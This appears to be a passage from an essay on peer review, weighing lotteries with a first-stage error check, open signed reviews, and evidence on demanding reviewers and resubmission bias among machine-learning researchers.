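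Outsiders with a grand theory gain little from any of these lotteries unless they can pass the first stage. Removing that stage would be a mistake, because a draw from all submitted theories would pick good ones only as often as they occur among the submissions. A funder could instead ask first-stage reviewers to name a specific fatal error in each proposal, and enter the proposal in the draw if they can't.

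### Open review

Another approach is to publish reviews, so that readers can see whether reviewers refuted a theory or only dismissed it. Wolfram, who rejects anonymous review, invites signed comments on his own site. *Publishing Without Journals* describes an open archive with signed reviews for everyone, but it is only a proposal so far. The adversarial collaboration on consciousness went further by having both sides agree on the test, but such a collaboration is too expensive for most new theories.

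*Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) uses the reviewers' reports that *Nature Communications* publishes, and finds that papers with more demanding reviews tend to have higher impact. Demanding reviewers may improve papers, or they may ask for more when a paper already looks important. The reports cover only papers the journal published, so they cannot show how many good papers demanding reviewers turned away.

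Openness can also hurt authors whose work is rejected. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found support for open review, but more than half of those who had avoided fully open conferences mentioned resubmission bias, reviewers' tendency to rate a paper lower when they know it was rejected before. Some said they had received word-for-word copies of old reviews after substantially changing the paper. Several rejections in a row may therefore be little more evidence against a paper than the first alone. An author who has corrected the original fault could reduce the problem by publishing a reply next to the old review, so that new reviewers could check whether the correction works.
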